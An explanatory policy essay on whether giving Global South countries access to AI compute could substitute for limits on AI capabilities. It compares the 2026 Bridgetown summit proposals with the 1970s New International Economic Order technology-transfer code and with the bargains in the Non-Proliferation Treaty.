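# Access to AI compute for the Global South, and whether it can substitute for restraint on AI capabilities

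## Access, restraint and the bargains that join them

AI compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Two countries hold most of it. UN officials, diplomats and researchers have proposed that these countries share some with the developing countries of the Global South, often as part of a bargain that also includes safety rules. Whether sharing compute can substitute for restraint, meaning limits on how capable AI systems become, depends on what is shared and who gives something up.

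Access and restraint both came up in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, when the UN and the government of Barbados co-hosted a summit on AI safety. Participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said they had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, under human control. Nobody signed an agreement to exchange chips for rules. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the risk framework under discussion that "it's not a treaty", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to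 respond* (2026).

Suppose, though, that a small state were offered hours on a regional GPU cluster in return for taking on duties to test AI systems and report incidents. Developers in California and Hangzhou would go on training larger models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and also that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A finance minister could reasonably accept the offer, but it is much less clear that the deal would slow the development of AI.

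### Forms of access, and who can end them

Training an AI model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Producing one answer with the finished model takes far less computation, but the total grows with each answer. A country can therefore have enough compute to run good models but far too little to train one.

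Most users reach frontier models through the developer's servers, and the developer keeps the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and adapt a copy without asking permission. These arrangements, together with renting or owning the hardware, form a rough scale of how much control the user has.

| Form of access | What the recipient decides | Who can end it |
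|---|---|---|
| Use of an application, such as a chatbot | What to ask | The developer, or a government with authority over it |
| Metered use of a model on the developer's servers | What to build on top of the model | The same parties, who can also reprice it or refuse one customer |
| Rented compute | Which models to run or train | The data centre's owner, or a government with authority over the owner |
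| Downloaded weights | How to adapt the model and who may use it | Nobody, for the copy in hand; the developer, for later versions |
| An owned data centre | All of the above, up to its capacity | Nobody abroad, for chips already running; chip makers and exporting governments, for the next ones |

Mottley said Barbados should be able to cut off a frontier developer's models in an emergency, and that this power should be a condition of the sale. Whoever hosts the compute can already set prices, decide what may run and switch off access altogether, according to the South African Institute of International Affairs in *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* Access can also end without anyone deciding to end it. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, describes how strikes on Gulf data centres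 in June 2026 knocked out banking, payments and transport services in neighbouring states that had no part in the war. A regional pool brings control over access closer to home, but most members still depend on a data centre in a neighbouring country.

A provider cannot switch off model weights that a state has already downloaded. According to SAIIA, this is why Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama. But a ministry that runs open weights on rented machines still depends on the company that owns the machines. The arrangements in the table are therefore not really alternatives, since a state may rely on several at once, and its position is only as secure as the weakest of them. SAIIA also notes that Chinese firms have begun to hold back their best systems, which means that downloaded copies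 will slowly fall behind, although they will keep working.

Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, in a study that circulates in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), ask how much AI compute sits on a country's territory, where the companies that own it are from, and where the chip vendors are from. A country can host a lot of compute while foreign companies own it and supply the chips. Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as "sovereign" AI increase domestic control over data and infrastructure, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that they often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers.

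The ability to cut off access can both help and hurt a bargain. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) borrows from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman the point that whoever runs a hub can watch the traffic and shut a user out. A provider of rented compute can likewise look for signs of a broken promise and punish one. But it can also use that power in a quarrel unrelated to AI safety, and a recipient who expects this will value the offer less. A gift of weights or hardware is more credible to the recipient, but it gives the donor almost no way to enforce the recipient's side of the deal.

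### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. All other countries, including those of Europe, Japan and the Gulf monarchies, share the remaining 18 per cent. Electrical capacity is similarly concentrated. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) reports that the United States had 67 per cent of the AI data-centre power identified worldwide in 2024, and the ten largest national markets had 93 per cent. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

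Africa has roughly 15,000 GPUs, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The *AI Index Report* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used to measure compute. Even if every African GPU were an H100, the continent would have less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Its share of all data-centre capacity is higher, but *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) still puts it under one per cent, for 18 per cent of the world's people. Public clouds do little to make up for this shortage. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers who mapped them found AI chips in 33 countries and infrastructure for training in only 24.

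"Global South" is a loose name for the countries that fare worst in these figures. It usually covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia outside the richest economies. China often claims a place in it, but in any bargain over AI it belongs with the United States, as a frontier state that hosts developers of the most capable models. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024), objected to treating the rest as one bloc and grouped them by energy supply and AI industry. Chad, Sudan, Cambodia and Myanmar lack reliable power as well as compute. Chile, Uruguay, Mexico and Egypt have workable grids and small AI sectors. India, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand have growing AI industries but too little electricity to power them. Ereli, who ranks states by their capacity to produce AI, puts India and several Gulf states in the same tier as the European Union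 and the United Kingdom.

These differences determine each state's outside option, meaning what it can get without joining a bargain. A Gulf monarchy can pay for chips, and India has a national compute programme. Many other governments carry too much debt for costly AI industrial policy, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, though even they can download open weights. This makes an exchange hard to design, because the more capability a state has to give up, the less it needs the offer.

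### Whose restraint

"Restraint" in these debates can refer to different promises. Leader restraint is a limit that frontier states accept on building or deploying more capable systems. Recipient restraint is a limit that states receiving access accept on building or acquiring their own capable systems. Rule acceptance covers duties to report incidents, admit inspectors, secure data centres or keep chips from being resold. A government can accept all these duties without giving up any capability. Officials tend to call all three kinds of promise safety commitments, which makes it easy to mistake a recipient's agreement to a reporting rule for a limit on capabilities.

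A promise to stay below the threshold that Stauffacher suggests for binding rules would barely restrict African governments today. The rules would start at models trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) that also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a real training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. If Africa's 15,000 GPUs were all H100s in one building with no other work, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months and 10²⁷ in more than five years. In reality the chips are of mixed types and sit in several countries under different owners. A promise to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, would start to restrict those governments, because the same hypothetical cluster could reach it in about three weeks.

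Recipient restraint could still matter if the United States and China accepted limits. A developer might then look for a country with cheap power and no limits in which to carry on, and promises by recipient states would prevent that. On this argument, the value of recipient restraint depends largely on leader restraint. Without limits at the frontier, developers have none to evade by moving abroad, and a promise by Chile or Kenya not to host a giant training run would not slow the leading developers.

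### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that access can substitute for restraint has at least three readings, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

A state might agree to forgo some AI capability of its own in return for access to compute or models. This exchange produces real restraint only if the state could otherwise have developed that capability, and if the access doesn't provide it anyway. The second condition is hard to meet, because a large cluster that the recipient controls is exactly what a limit on training would be meant to prevent. Metered use of someone else's model avoids this problem, but it is a weak inducement because commercial developers sell it to almost anyone.

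Access might instead compensate other countries for a lack of restraint by the leaders. Frontier developers would continue their work, and other countries would receive compute in return for bearing part of the risk. Gill said that a couple of places develop the models, but "the risk can travel anywhere". Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, he said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Access can reduce some of this risk. A government with compute and trained staff can test a foreign model in its own languages before a hospital relies on it, and can respond faster to an AI-assisted cyberattack. But GPUs in the Caribbean offer no protection if a developer loses control of a frontier system, so access would then compensate for the danger without reducing it. Any such bargain therefore needs to be assessed on whether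 access reduces the recipient's exposure or only makes it more tolerable.

The remaining possibility is displacement, in which access replaces restraint as the subject of the agreement. Governments arrive to discuss limits on frontier systems and leave with pledges on data centres and training courses. Showing that this happened requires evidence that someone put leader restraint on the agenda and that it dropped out as the access provisions grew. A declaration with no limits in it is not enough, since a development agreement may never have been about limits. A respectable defence of the trade is that talks about compute at least include countries that have been left out, and limits could come up later. Stauffacher, citing a UN advisory body, notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. The opposing worry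 is that a successful access programme removes the grievance that gave those countries a reason to press the frontier states at all.

Stauffacher treats access as a complement to restraint, because he expects no binding regime on extreme risks to win broad support without access. This is compatible with everything above, since access can be necessary for an agreement on limits without being a substitute for them.

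### Sovereign AI

Many recipient governments say they want "sovereign AI", a phrase that makes it hard to tell whether they would accept any limit. Stauffacher distinguishes three ambitions it covers. Infrastructure sovereignty is control over data centres and cloud services, which governments want mainly for resilience. Capability sovereignty means training frontier-class models at home. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content.

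Only capability sovereignty conflicts directly with restraint, because a limit on frontier training forbids what the state wants to do. Stauffacher adds that capability sovereignty sets off competition, which erodes a country's incentive to accept outside safety constraints. Regulatory sovereignty leaves companies with different rules in different countries, and a state that insists on it may refuse inspectors, which makes rule acceptance harder to get. But a government can write its own law on political content or health data and still agree that nobody on its soil will train a model above a given size.

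Infrastructure sovereignty is mostly harmless to restraint, but less so at large scale. A few thousand GPUs running an adapted open model in Swahili or Quechua would not breach any plausible limit on AI capabilities. A national cluster many times that size, even if a government bought it for resilience and justified it with the same arguments, could train a frontier-class model if a later government chose to. The cluster would then count as infrastructure or capability depending on how the state used it, which outsiders could verify only with some right to inspect.

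## The New International Economic Order and the code on technology transfer

In the spring of 1974, half a century before the Bridgetown summit, developing countries jointly called for a New International Economic Order (NIEO) at a special session of the UN General Assembly. They wanted rules for trade, finance and investment that would favour poorer states. They also demanded access to industrial countries' technology and a code of conduct for technology transfer, which diplomats negotiated well into the 1980s but governments never adopted. The episode is a close precedent for a bloc of states claiming technology as something owed to them, but a much weaker one for exchanging access for restraint, because the bloc offered no restraint.

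### The resolutions of 1974

The session's timing was due to oil. Arab producers had restricted supplies after the war of October 1973 to punish the West for supporting Israel. France called for an energy conference. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, objected, and President Houari Boumedienne of Algeria suggested that the UN discuss all raw materials instead. According to Toye (2014), in *UNCTAD at 50*, this wider agenda won enough votes for a special session, the first the Assembly had devoted to an economic issue. UNCTAD is the UN Conference on Trade and Development, where the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, did much of its bargaining.

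On 1 May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote. Resolution 3201, the *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order*, set out principles, including that developing countries should have "access to the achievements of modern science and technology" and help in creating their own. To carry out these principles, Resolution 3202, the *Programme of Action on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order*, called on governments to write a code of conduct on technology transfer suited to developing countries, supply modern technology on better terms, expand research assistance and stop sellers from abusing their rights. Its technology section lists five items under the words "All efforts should be made", but sets no funding amounts or deadlines and names no specific technologies.

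In December 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 1974). Under Article 13, every state has the right to benefit from advances in science and technology, and all states should make it easier for developing countries to obtain them. The article also protects "all legitimate interests", including those of the technology's owners. It calls for further "guidelines or regulations" on transfer, which left open whether the rules would be binding. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the rights in Article 13 would have had legal force only if governments had written them into a binding instrument, such as a mandatory code.

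The sponsors ruled out most forms of exchange in advance. Aid was to be free of political or military conditions, trade preferences were to be non-reciprocal, and the technology clauses did not require recipients to give up any capability in return. The only passage about giving up a dangerous capability is Article 15 of the Charter, which gives all states a duty to promote general disarmament and to spend a substantial part of the savings on developing countries. That duty would have fallen mostly on the big military powers, which would have had to both disarm and provide the money.

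### Oil and the search for other leverage

The bloc had reason to think it could insist. Delegates in New York praised OPEC's use of oil as a weapon, and the Assembly's Programme of Action described the exporters' action as "legitimate and perfectly justified". Most members of the Group of 77 imported oil and were paying the higher price, so in the same paragraph the Assembly asked for urgent help for developing countries that were struggling with it. Toye nevertheless finds that the price rise united the group. Other exporters hoped to do with copper or rubber what OPEC had done with oil, and Article 5 of the Charter gave them the right to form producers' associations and obliged other states not to retaliate.

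UNCTAD's secretary-general, Gamani Corea, proposed a less confrontational version. A new agency would buy and sell stocks of many commodities to steady their prices, and a common fund of about $6 billion, drawn partly from the oil exporters' surpluses, would finance the stocks. Industrial countries were willing to discuss it because they were worried about supplies and preferred price stabilisation to a series of new cartels. But some producers already belonged to agreements on single commodities and feared outside interference. To keep Latin American support, the Group of 77 decided in 1976 that the fund would work only through such agreements. By the time governments settled the fund's constitution in 1980, they had concluded only one new commodity agreement, on natural rubber. Toye attributes this to the difficulty of finding commodities for which such an agreement could work, rather than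 to American obstruction, since the Carter administration was willing to consider an agreement on copper as well.

A less famous dispute over monetary reform shows more clearly that the bloc's leverage depended on rich countries needing its votes. The Group of 77 wanted the International Monetary Fund to direct part of a new reserve asset, the special drawing right, towards development. Its members could block any amendment to the Fund's articles by voting together, and in the early 1970s the rich countries seemed to need an amendment because the system of fixed exchange rates had broken down. Then they found that they could manage with floating rates, so they no longer needed votes to approve a new system, and the proposal disappeared from the agenda.

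### The negotiations on a code

The idea of a technology code was older than the NIEO. During the 1950s and 1960s, firms in developing countries licensed more and more foreign technology, and some of their governments came to regard the terms as abusive. Delegates argued about a code at UNCTAD's third conference, in Santiago in 1972, where the Group of 77 was itself divided, according to STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*. Members of Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned with arms control, later drafted a code to try to break the impasse. The Western industrial countries, which negotiated in UNCTAD as Group B, rejected the draft, and almost a decade of unproductive debate followed, a participant told STEPS Centre.

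Between 1976 and 1980 negotiators agreed on much of the code, including most of a list of objectionable licence terms. UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1985) gives the text as it stood at the close of the conference's sixth and last session. It defines technology transfer as the transfer of "systematic knowledge" for making a product, applying a process or rendering a service, and excludes the mere sale or lease of goods. It then lists fourteen restrictive practices. For example, a supplier should not demand exclusive rights to the buyer's improvements, stop the buyer from doing research or adapting the technology, force it to take unwanted goods, or forbid exports. Most of the practices carry qualifications, and Group B wanted to add "unreasonably" or "unduly" to many of them.

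The blocs mostly agreed on which practices to list, but not on when a listed practice was wrong. Suppose a Dutch company licenses a chemical process to a Brazilian one and forbids it to export the product. Group B favoured a competition test, under which the ban would be objectionable if it both went further than the Dutch company needed to protect its rights and significantly reduced competition in a market. The Group of 77 favoured a development test, under which the ban would be judged by its effects on Brazil's industry and exports and could fail even if it left competition intact.

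Each side defended its own law. Several developing countries screened technology contracts as part of their control of foreign investment, to balance bargaining strength. Many had no antitrust law or had seldom applied it to licensing. Western countries had antitrust law, and their courts treated licensing as useful but always somewhat restrictive.

| Dispute | Group of 77 | Group B | Compromise on the table in 1985 |
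|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A binding instrument | Guidelines | Recommendations, with a review of their legal status after five years |
| Test for a licence term | Harm to the buyer's development | Undue restriction of competition | Both effects, with the wording on competition still open |
| Deals inside one multinational | Covered, and subject to the host country's laws and development policies | Exempt | Acceptable, perhaps on condition that they comply with those laws and policies |
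| Law of the contract | At first, the law of the receiving country, whose courts would also hear disputes | The law the parties choose, with arbitration | The parties' choice, subject to national rules that no contract can set aside |

The Soviet bloc countries, Group D, sided with the developing countries on several points. Their text left open whether the code would be binding and declared only that it "is established".

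In the last days of the 1985 session, the negotiators concentrated on deals between a parent company and its subsidiaries. These deals mattered because a multinational that could exempt its own subsidiaries would have escaped the code in many of the countries where it operated. Raghavan (1985), in *Technology Code Negotiations Fail*, reported that the negotiators worked through two nights on a formula that would accept such deals if they complied with the host country's laws and declared development policies. Sources in the Group of 77 told Raghavan that the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States had refused anything that would oblige multinationals to follow national law in this way. This is one side's account, but the bracketed text in the draft shows the same dispute.

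In 1987 UNCTAD invited experts from industrial and developing countries to suggest how to resolve the deadlock. Their report, in UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988), recommended the competition test. They argued that developing countries would lose little by accepting it, because the code did not override national law and each government could keep applying a development test at home. That is probably right, but it also means the compromise would have changed little. Governments did not adopt it. The UN declared in the early 1990s that the conditions for agreement did not exist, and UNCTAD's secretary-general proposed suspending the talks in *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995).

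### Two duties that did become law

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made technology transfer a binding duty, which the code never did. A company that wanted to mine the seabed beyond national waters needed a contract from a new International Seabed Authority. Under Annex III, Article 5, the company had to promise to supply its mining technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms if the enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. The company had a similar duty to developing states that mined sites reserved for them.

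This arrangement dealt with private ownership by having the company itself make the promise, as a condition of getting a legally secure mine site. But it could work only if companies and their governments wanted a site from the Authority. The Reagan administration refused to sign the convention and listed mandatory technology transfer among its objections, and other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994 governments adopted an implementing agreement under which Article 5 "shall not apply". The enterprise and developing states would instead look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and the Authority could ask companies and governments to co-operate. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom then joined. Commercial mining had not begun, so no company had been required to hand over its technology.

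TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, came the same year. In 1989 the developing countries' spokesman at an UNCTAD committee, Luis Luna of Colombia, had urged the industrial countries to finish the technology code instead of concentrating on intellectual property, according to SUNS (1989), a bulletin on trade diplomacy. TRIPS instead strengthened the rights of technology owners and tied them to the trading system. Article 40 does let governments act against abusive licence terms, and UNCTAD's secretary-general noted that these were the first rules on the subject in a binding international instrument. Group B had refused binding rules on licensing for a decade and accepted them once they used its own standard, the competition test.

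Under Article 66.2 of TRIPS, developed countries also "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries. The article does not say how large the incentives must be, and no company has to respond. In 2003, WTO members agreed that developed countries would report regularly on what they had done. Suerie Moon, in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (2008), reviewed the reports and found that many of the listed programmes were not aimed at the least developed countries or had little to do with technology transfer. Because governments report on themselves without a baseline, the reports cannot show how much technology would have been transferred anyway, and the article's effect may be somewhat better or worse than they suggest. They do show that a government can easily count its existing aid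 as compliance with a vague duty.

### Why the demands failed

The most familiar explanation is that developing countries lost leverage. By the 1980s many were deep in debt and needed foreign investment. Gilman, in *The NIEO as Usable Past*, describes how lenders in Washington reversed the NIEO's diagnosis, expecting poor countries to reform their own policies while the international system stayed as it was. UNCTAD's experts also saw governments relaxing their rules on screening technology contracts and limiting the profits that companies could take home. This weakened the case for a code from both sides. The draft had offered suppliers fair treatment and protection for their property in return for limits on what they could put in a licence. Once governments were offering fair treatment anyway to attract investors, suppliers had less reason to accept those limits.

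The dates do not fit this explanation perfectly. Progress slowed from 1980, two years before Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, the usual starting point of the debt crisis. Group B had also turned down the Pugwash draft at the start. Debt seems to explain why developing countries gave up on the code better than it explains why industrial countries never accepted it.

Divisions within the Group of 77 damaged the commodity plan, as the compromise of 1976 shows. The group had no secretariat because its members could not agree where to put one or who should pay for it, so it took much of its agenda from UNCTAD's staff. But it stayed reasonably united on the technology code. In 1985 it was still presenting common texts, and the deadlock was with Group B.

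Private ownership explains more of the code's history. Under the chapter on special treatment, governments of developed countries are to give developing countries "the freest and fullest possible access" to technology that is not subject to private decisions. For technology that is, governments are to facilitate access "to the extent practicable". Most commercially valuable technology was privately controlled. Ownership was not an absolute barrier, because Western governments could have regulated the companies more strictly. But they saw no gain in doing so, and the talks broke down over this point.

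The demands also had faults. A development test is hard to write into an international rule, because each government decides what its development requires, and a company cannot know in advance which clauses will be lawful. A supplier that dislikes the permitted terms can also refuse to license. The experts replied that reasonable, harmonised rules would make suppliers more willing, which is plausible but was never tested. And a licence does not by itself create the ability to use the technology it covers. An UNCTAD working group concluded in the 1990s that acquiring technological capability was not "instantaneous, costless or automatic", even for technology already in wide use elsewhere.

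Some historians put more weight on deliberate opposition. Svetličič (2022) quotes Gilman's earlier view that northern leaders defeated the NIEO by a concerted strategy and that the South's own strategic choices made things worse. The record of the code is consistent with this, although northern governments may not have needed much of a strategy on technology, because they already had the arrangement they wanted and could keep it by not signing. Most of the wider programme's proposals never came close to implementation either, according to *The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization*.

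### Who draws the comparison today

The NIEO has admirers again. For its fiftieth anniversary, Progressive International, a left-wing political network, published a new programme of action that explicitly updates the strategy of 1974. The network wants southern governments to form clubs of mineral exporters, buyers and debtors, with the debtors threatening a coordinated default. It hopes that pressure over debt will also shift the balance of power on technology. Gilman sees the NIEO's successor mainly in climate negotiations, where developing countries again ask for technology and money as compensation for a historic wrong.

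Writers on AI more often leave the comparison implicit or choose another precedent. Musavuli (2025), in *Digital Bandung*, models a proposal on the 1955 conference of Asian and African leaders at Bandung. Southern countries would bargain collectively with technology companies, set common standards and build regional data centres. Musavuli counts critical minerals among Africa's strengths. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that human rights law obliges states to co-operate in closing the AI divide, and that this should not depend on charity. They also propose phased access to compute. They base the duty on a treaty on economic and social rights, and their reasoning is close to Article 13 of the Charter.

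An article in Bot Populi, an online publication on digital policy, suggests exemptions from intellectual property rules for making GPUs, a proposal close to the old code. It also gives a reason to doubt that the bloc could win these exemptions. At the WTO's latest ministerial conference, the United States wanted a permanent ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, and Brazil was the only large southern internet economy to resist. India accepted a four-year pause, and China had already joined a separate arrangement that rules out such duties until a review after five years. Neither this article nor Musavuli's offers any limit on AI capabilities in return for access, so the new demands resemble the old ones here.

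### How well the comparison holds

As in the 1970s, private companies own most of the technology, in this case the models and the compute, so a government that promises access has to buy it, build it or persuade a company to provide it. Governments do firmly control exports of advanced chips, but an export licence only permits a sale, and a poor country still has to pay for the chips.

The old draft would also not have covered much of what AI proposals now offer. Renting out GPU hours is a lease of goods or a service, and hardly a transfer of systematic knowledge. Trained weights and the skill to adapt them would be much closer to the definition. A code of the 1970s type might have been most relevant to contract terms. For instance, some AI developers forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing one, which resembles the restrictions on research and on competing technology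 that the draft listed.

The South has less to withhold than in 1974, at least compared with oil. Importers burned oil every day and could not replace it quickly, so a cut in supply hurt them within weeks. Musavuli points to the cobalt that the Democratic Republic of Congo supplies for electric vehicles and data centres, but a data centre does not consume cobalt as it runs. An embargo would raise the cost of new equipment, but existing chips would keep working and buyers would have time to find substitutes or other mines. Similarly, nobody can take back text that a developer has already used for training, although governments can still control new health records or recordings of local languages. Host countries can also refuse land and electricity for foreign data centres, which would matter more if fewer countries were competing to host them.

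Consent could give developing countries better leverage. If the United States and China wanted a limit on AI capabilities to hold everywhere, they would need other governments to sign and enforce it, and those governments could ask for compute in return. But such leverage can disappear quickly. In the dispute over special drawing rights, developing countries' votes had value only while the rich countries needed an amendment.

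AI also becomes outdated too quickly for a negotiation like the one over the code to keep up. The experts of 1987 already noted the "drastic shortening" of technologies' life-cycles, and the conference on the code took seven years to get from its first session to its sixth. A GPU bought at the start of such a process would be far behind the frontier by the end. The drafters suggested that a contract might give the buyer access to improvements for as long as it runs. For compute, this would mean regular new chips or a standing allocation of hours, and every renewal would give the provider another opportunity to stop. Age matters less for some uses. A clinic that needs to transcribe notes in Hausa, for example, can keep using a model that is well behind the frontier.

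Industrial know-how in the 1970s was slow to copy because much of it was in engineers' heads, and a blueprint without their help might be nearly useless. Model weights are a file, and a ministry can download an open model within hours without a code of conduct. Chips are much harder to copy. An exemption from intellectual property rules would give a country the right to copy a GPU's design, but it would still lack the factory, the machines inside it and the people who know how to run them. The complaint that the NIEO's supporters made about licences therefore applies least to open models, and their hope of building an industry at home is harder to realise for chips than it was for fertiliser or steel.

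The comparison with AI is weakest on danger to third parties. The draft code treated safety as a supplier's duty to the buyer, who should be told of any serious health, safety and environmental risks the supplier knew of. Industrial technology could also kill people outside the contract, as the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal did in 1984, but the thousands who died there lived near the plant. A stolen or misused AI model could do harm in countries far from the one that received it. Suppliers can therefore give safety as a reason for refusing access, which Group B could seldom do when it argued about property and competition. Recipients will have trouble telling when that reason is sincere.

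The same danger lets a recipient bargain with a promise not to build or spread a hazardous capability, which the sponsors of the NIEO mostly could not do. In 1974 few governments would have offered a developing country anything for not making fertiliser, but they would have done so for not making nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force since 1970.

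## The nuclear and ozone treaties, which paired access with restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains the exchange that the New International Economic Order lacked. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return they got a claim to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would negotiate disarmament. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began a comparable exchange over the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries extra time to give up the chemicals, and from 1990 it also gave them money, while rich countries cut their own use first. Almost every state belongs to both treaties, but the leading states have kept their ozone commitments far better than their nuclear ones.

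### The nuclear bargain

Four articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), set out most of the exchange of access for restraint. Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from making them, receiving them or seeking help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also bars all members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply.

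Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty counts only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, which permanently limits the category to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

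Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Recipient restraint was immediate and inspected. A non-nuclear state that diverts uranium to a bomb has broken its promise, and inspectors have a fair chance of finding out. Leader restraint was only a promise to pursue negotiations, and a nuclear-armed state that has kept its arsenal for half a century can still say it is doing so. The promise of access in Article IV was also vague. Much like the UN resolutions of 1974, it sets no sums or deadlines and names no technologies.

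Access to civilian nuclear technology probably did less to persuade states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty than the IAEA Bulletin (2005) implies. The Bulletin described the treaty as offering non-nuclear states rewards and benefits for forgoing weapons, and many developing countries see it the same way. But a state also gains when its neighbours promise not to build bombs, and allies such as Japan and West Germany had American protection. Many governments might have signed for those reasons even if Article IV, which covers peaceful nuclear technology, had been much weaker.

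Under Article V, the nuclear-armed states promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. Interest faded, and nobody ever supplied the service. An access commitment that names a particular technology can become outdated in this way, although one that names no technology, like Article IV, leaves the recipient with little to enforce.

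### From Atoms for Peace to the suppliers' rules

Governments began sharing nuclear technology well before the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and governments created the IAEA four years later. Brown writes in *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* that the purpose was to reduce the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. The United States and other suppliers provided research reactors, fuel and training, usually in return for a promise of peaceful use. American officials also expected to gain influence, and the National Security Council argued in a 1957 report that the US lead in peaceful uses would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

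India showed that a promise of peaceful use alone did little to prevent a nuclear test. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor and the United States had supplied the heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. It called the explosion peaceful, and it had not violated the NPT because it had never joined the treaty.

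The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for exports. They focused mostly on enrichment, which concentrates the useful form of uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Either can be used for a power programme or a bomb. During the 1970s the United States also objected to planned sales of such technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reports that it at least partly succeeded in blocking the exports or getting stricter safeguards in every case. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the buyer had built itself. The Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

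A club of exporters had thus added conditions to access for states that had already given up nuclear weapons. Developing countries still object. The Non-Aligned Movement, in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), called Article IV part of the treaty's "grand bargain" and complained of undue restrictions by "non inclusive" export control regimes. The movement claims that each state has a right to the full fuel cycle, including enrichment. In another statement, it argued that limits on transfers to a state under full safeguards are inconsistent with the treaty.

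The suppliers can fairly answer that the right in Article IV applies only "in conformity with" the ban on weapons, and that a state with an enrichment plant could leave the treaty on three months' notice and be close to a bomb. But this answer is harder to accept from governments that made an exception for India. In 2008 the Suppliers Group, at American urging, allowed civilian nuclear trade with India even though it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. India got much of the access without the restraint, and other members could reasonably ask what their own restraint had gained them.

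### What the IAEA's assistance amounts to

The IAEA provides the multilateral part of the access through its technical cooperation programme, which pays for training, experts and equipment. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) puts the programme's total resources at €135.4 million. The IAEA told its board that the programme reached 151 countries and territories in 2024, so the average was under €900,000 each, compared with several billion euros for a large power reactor.

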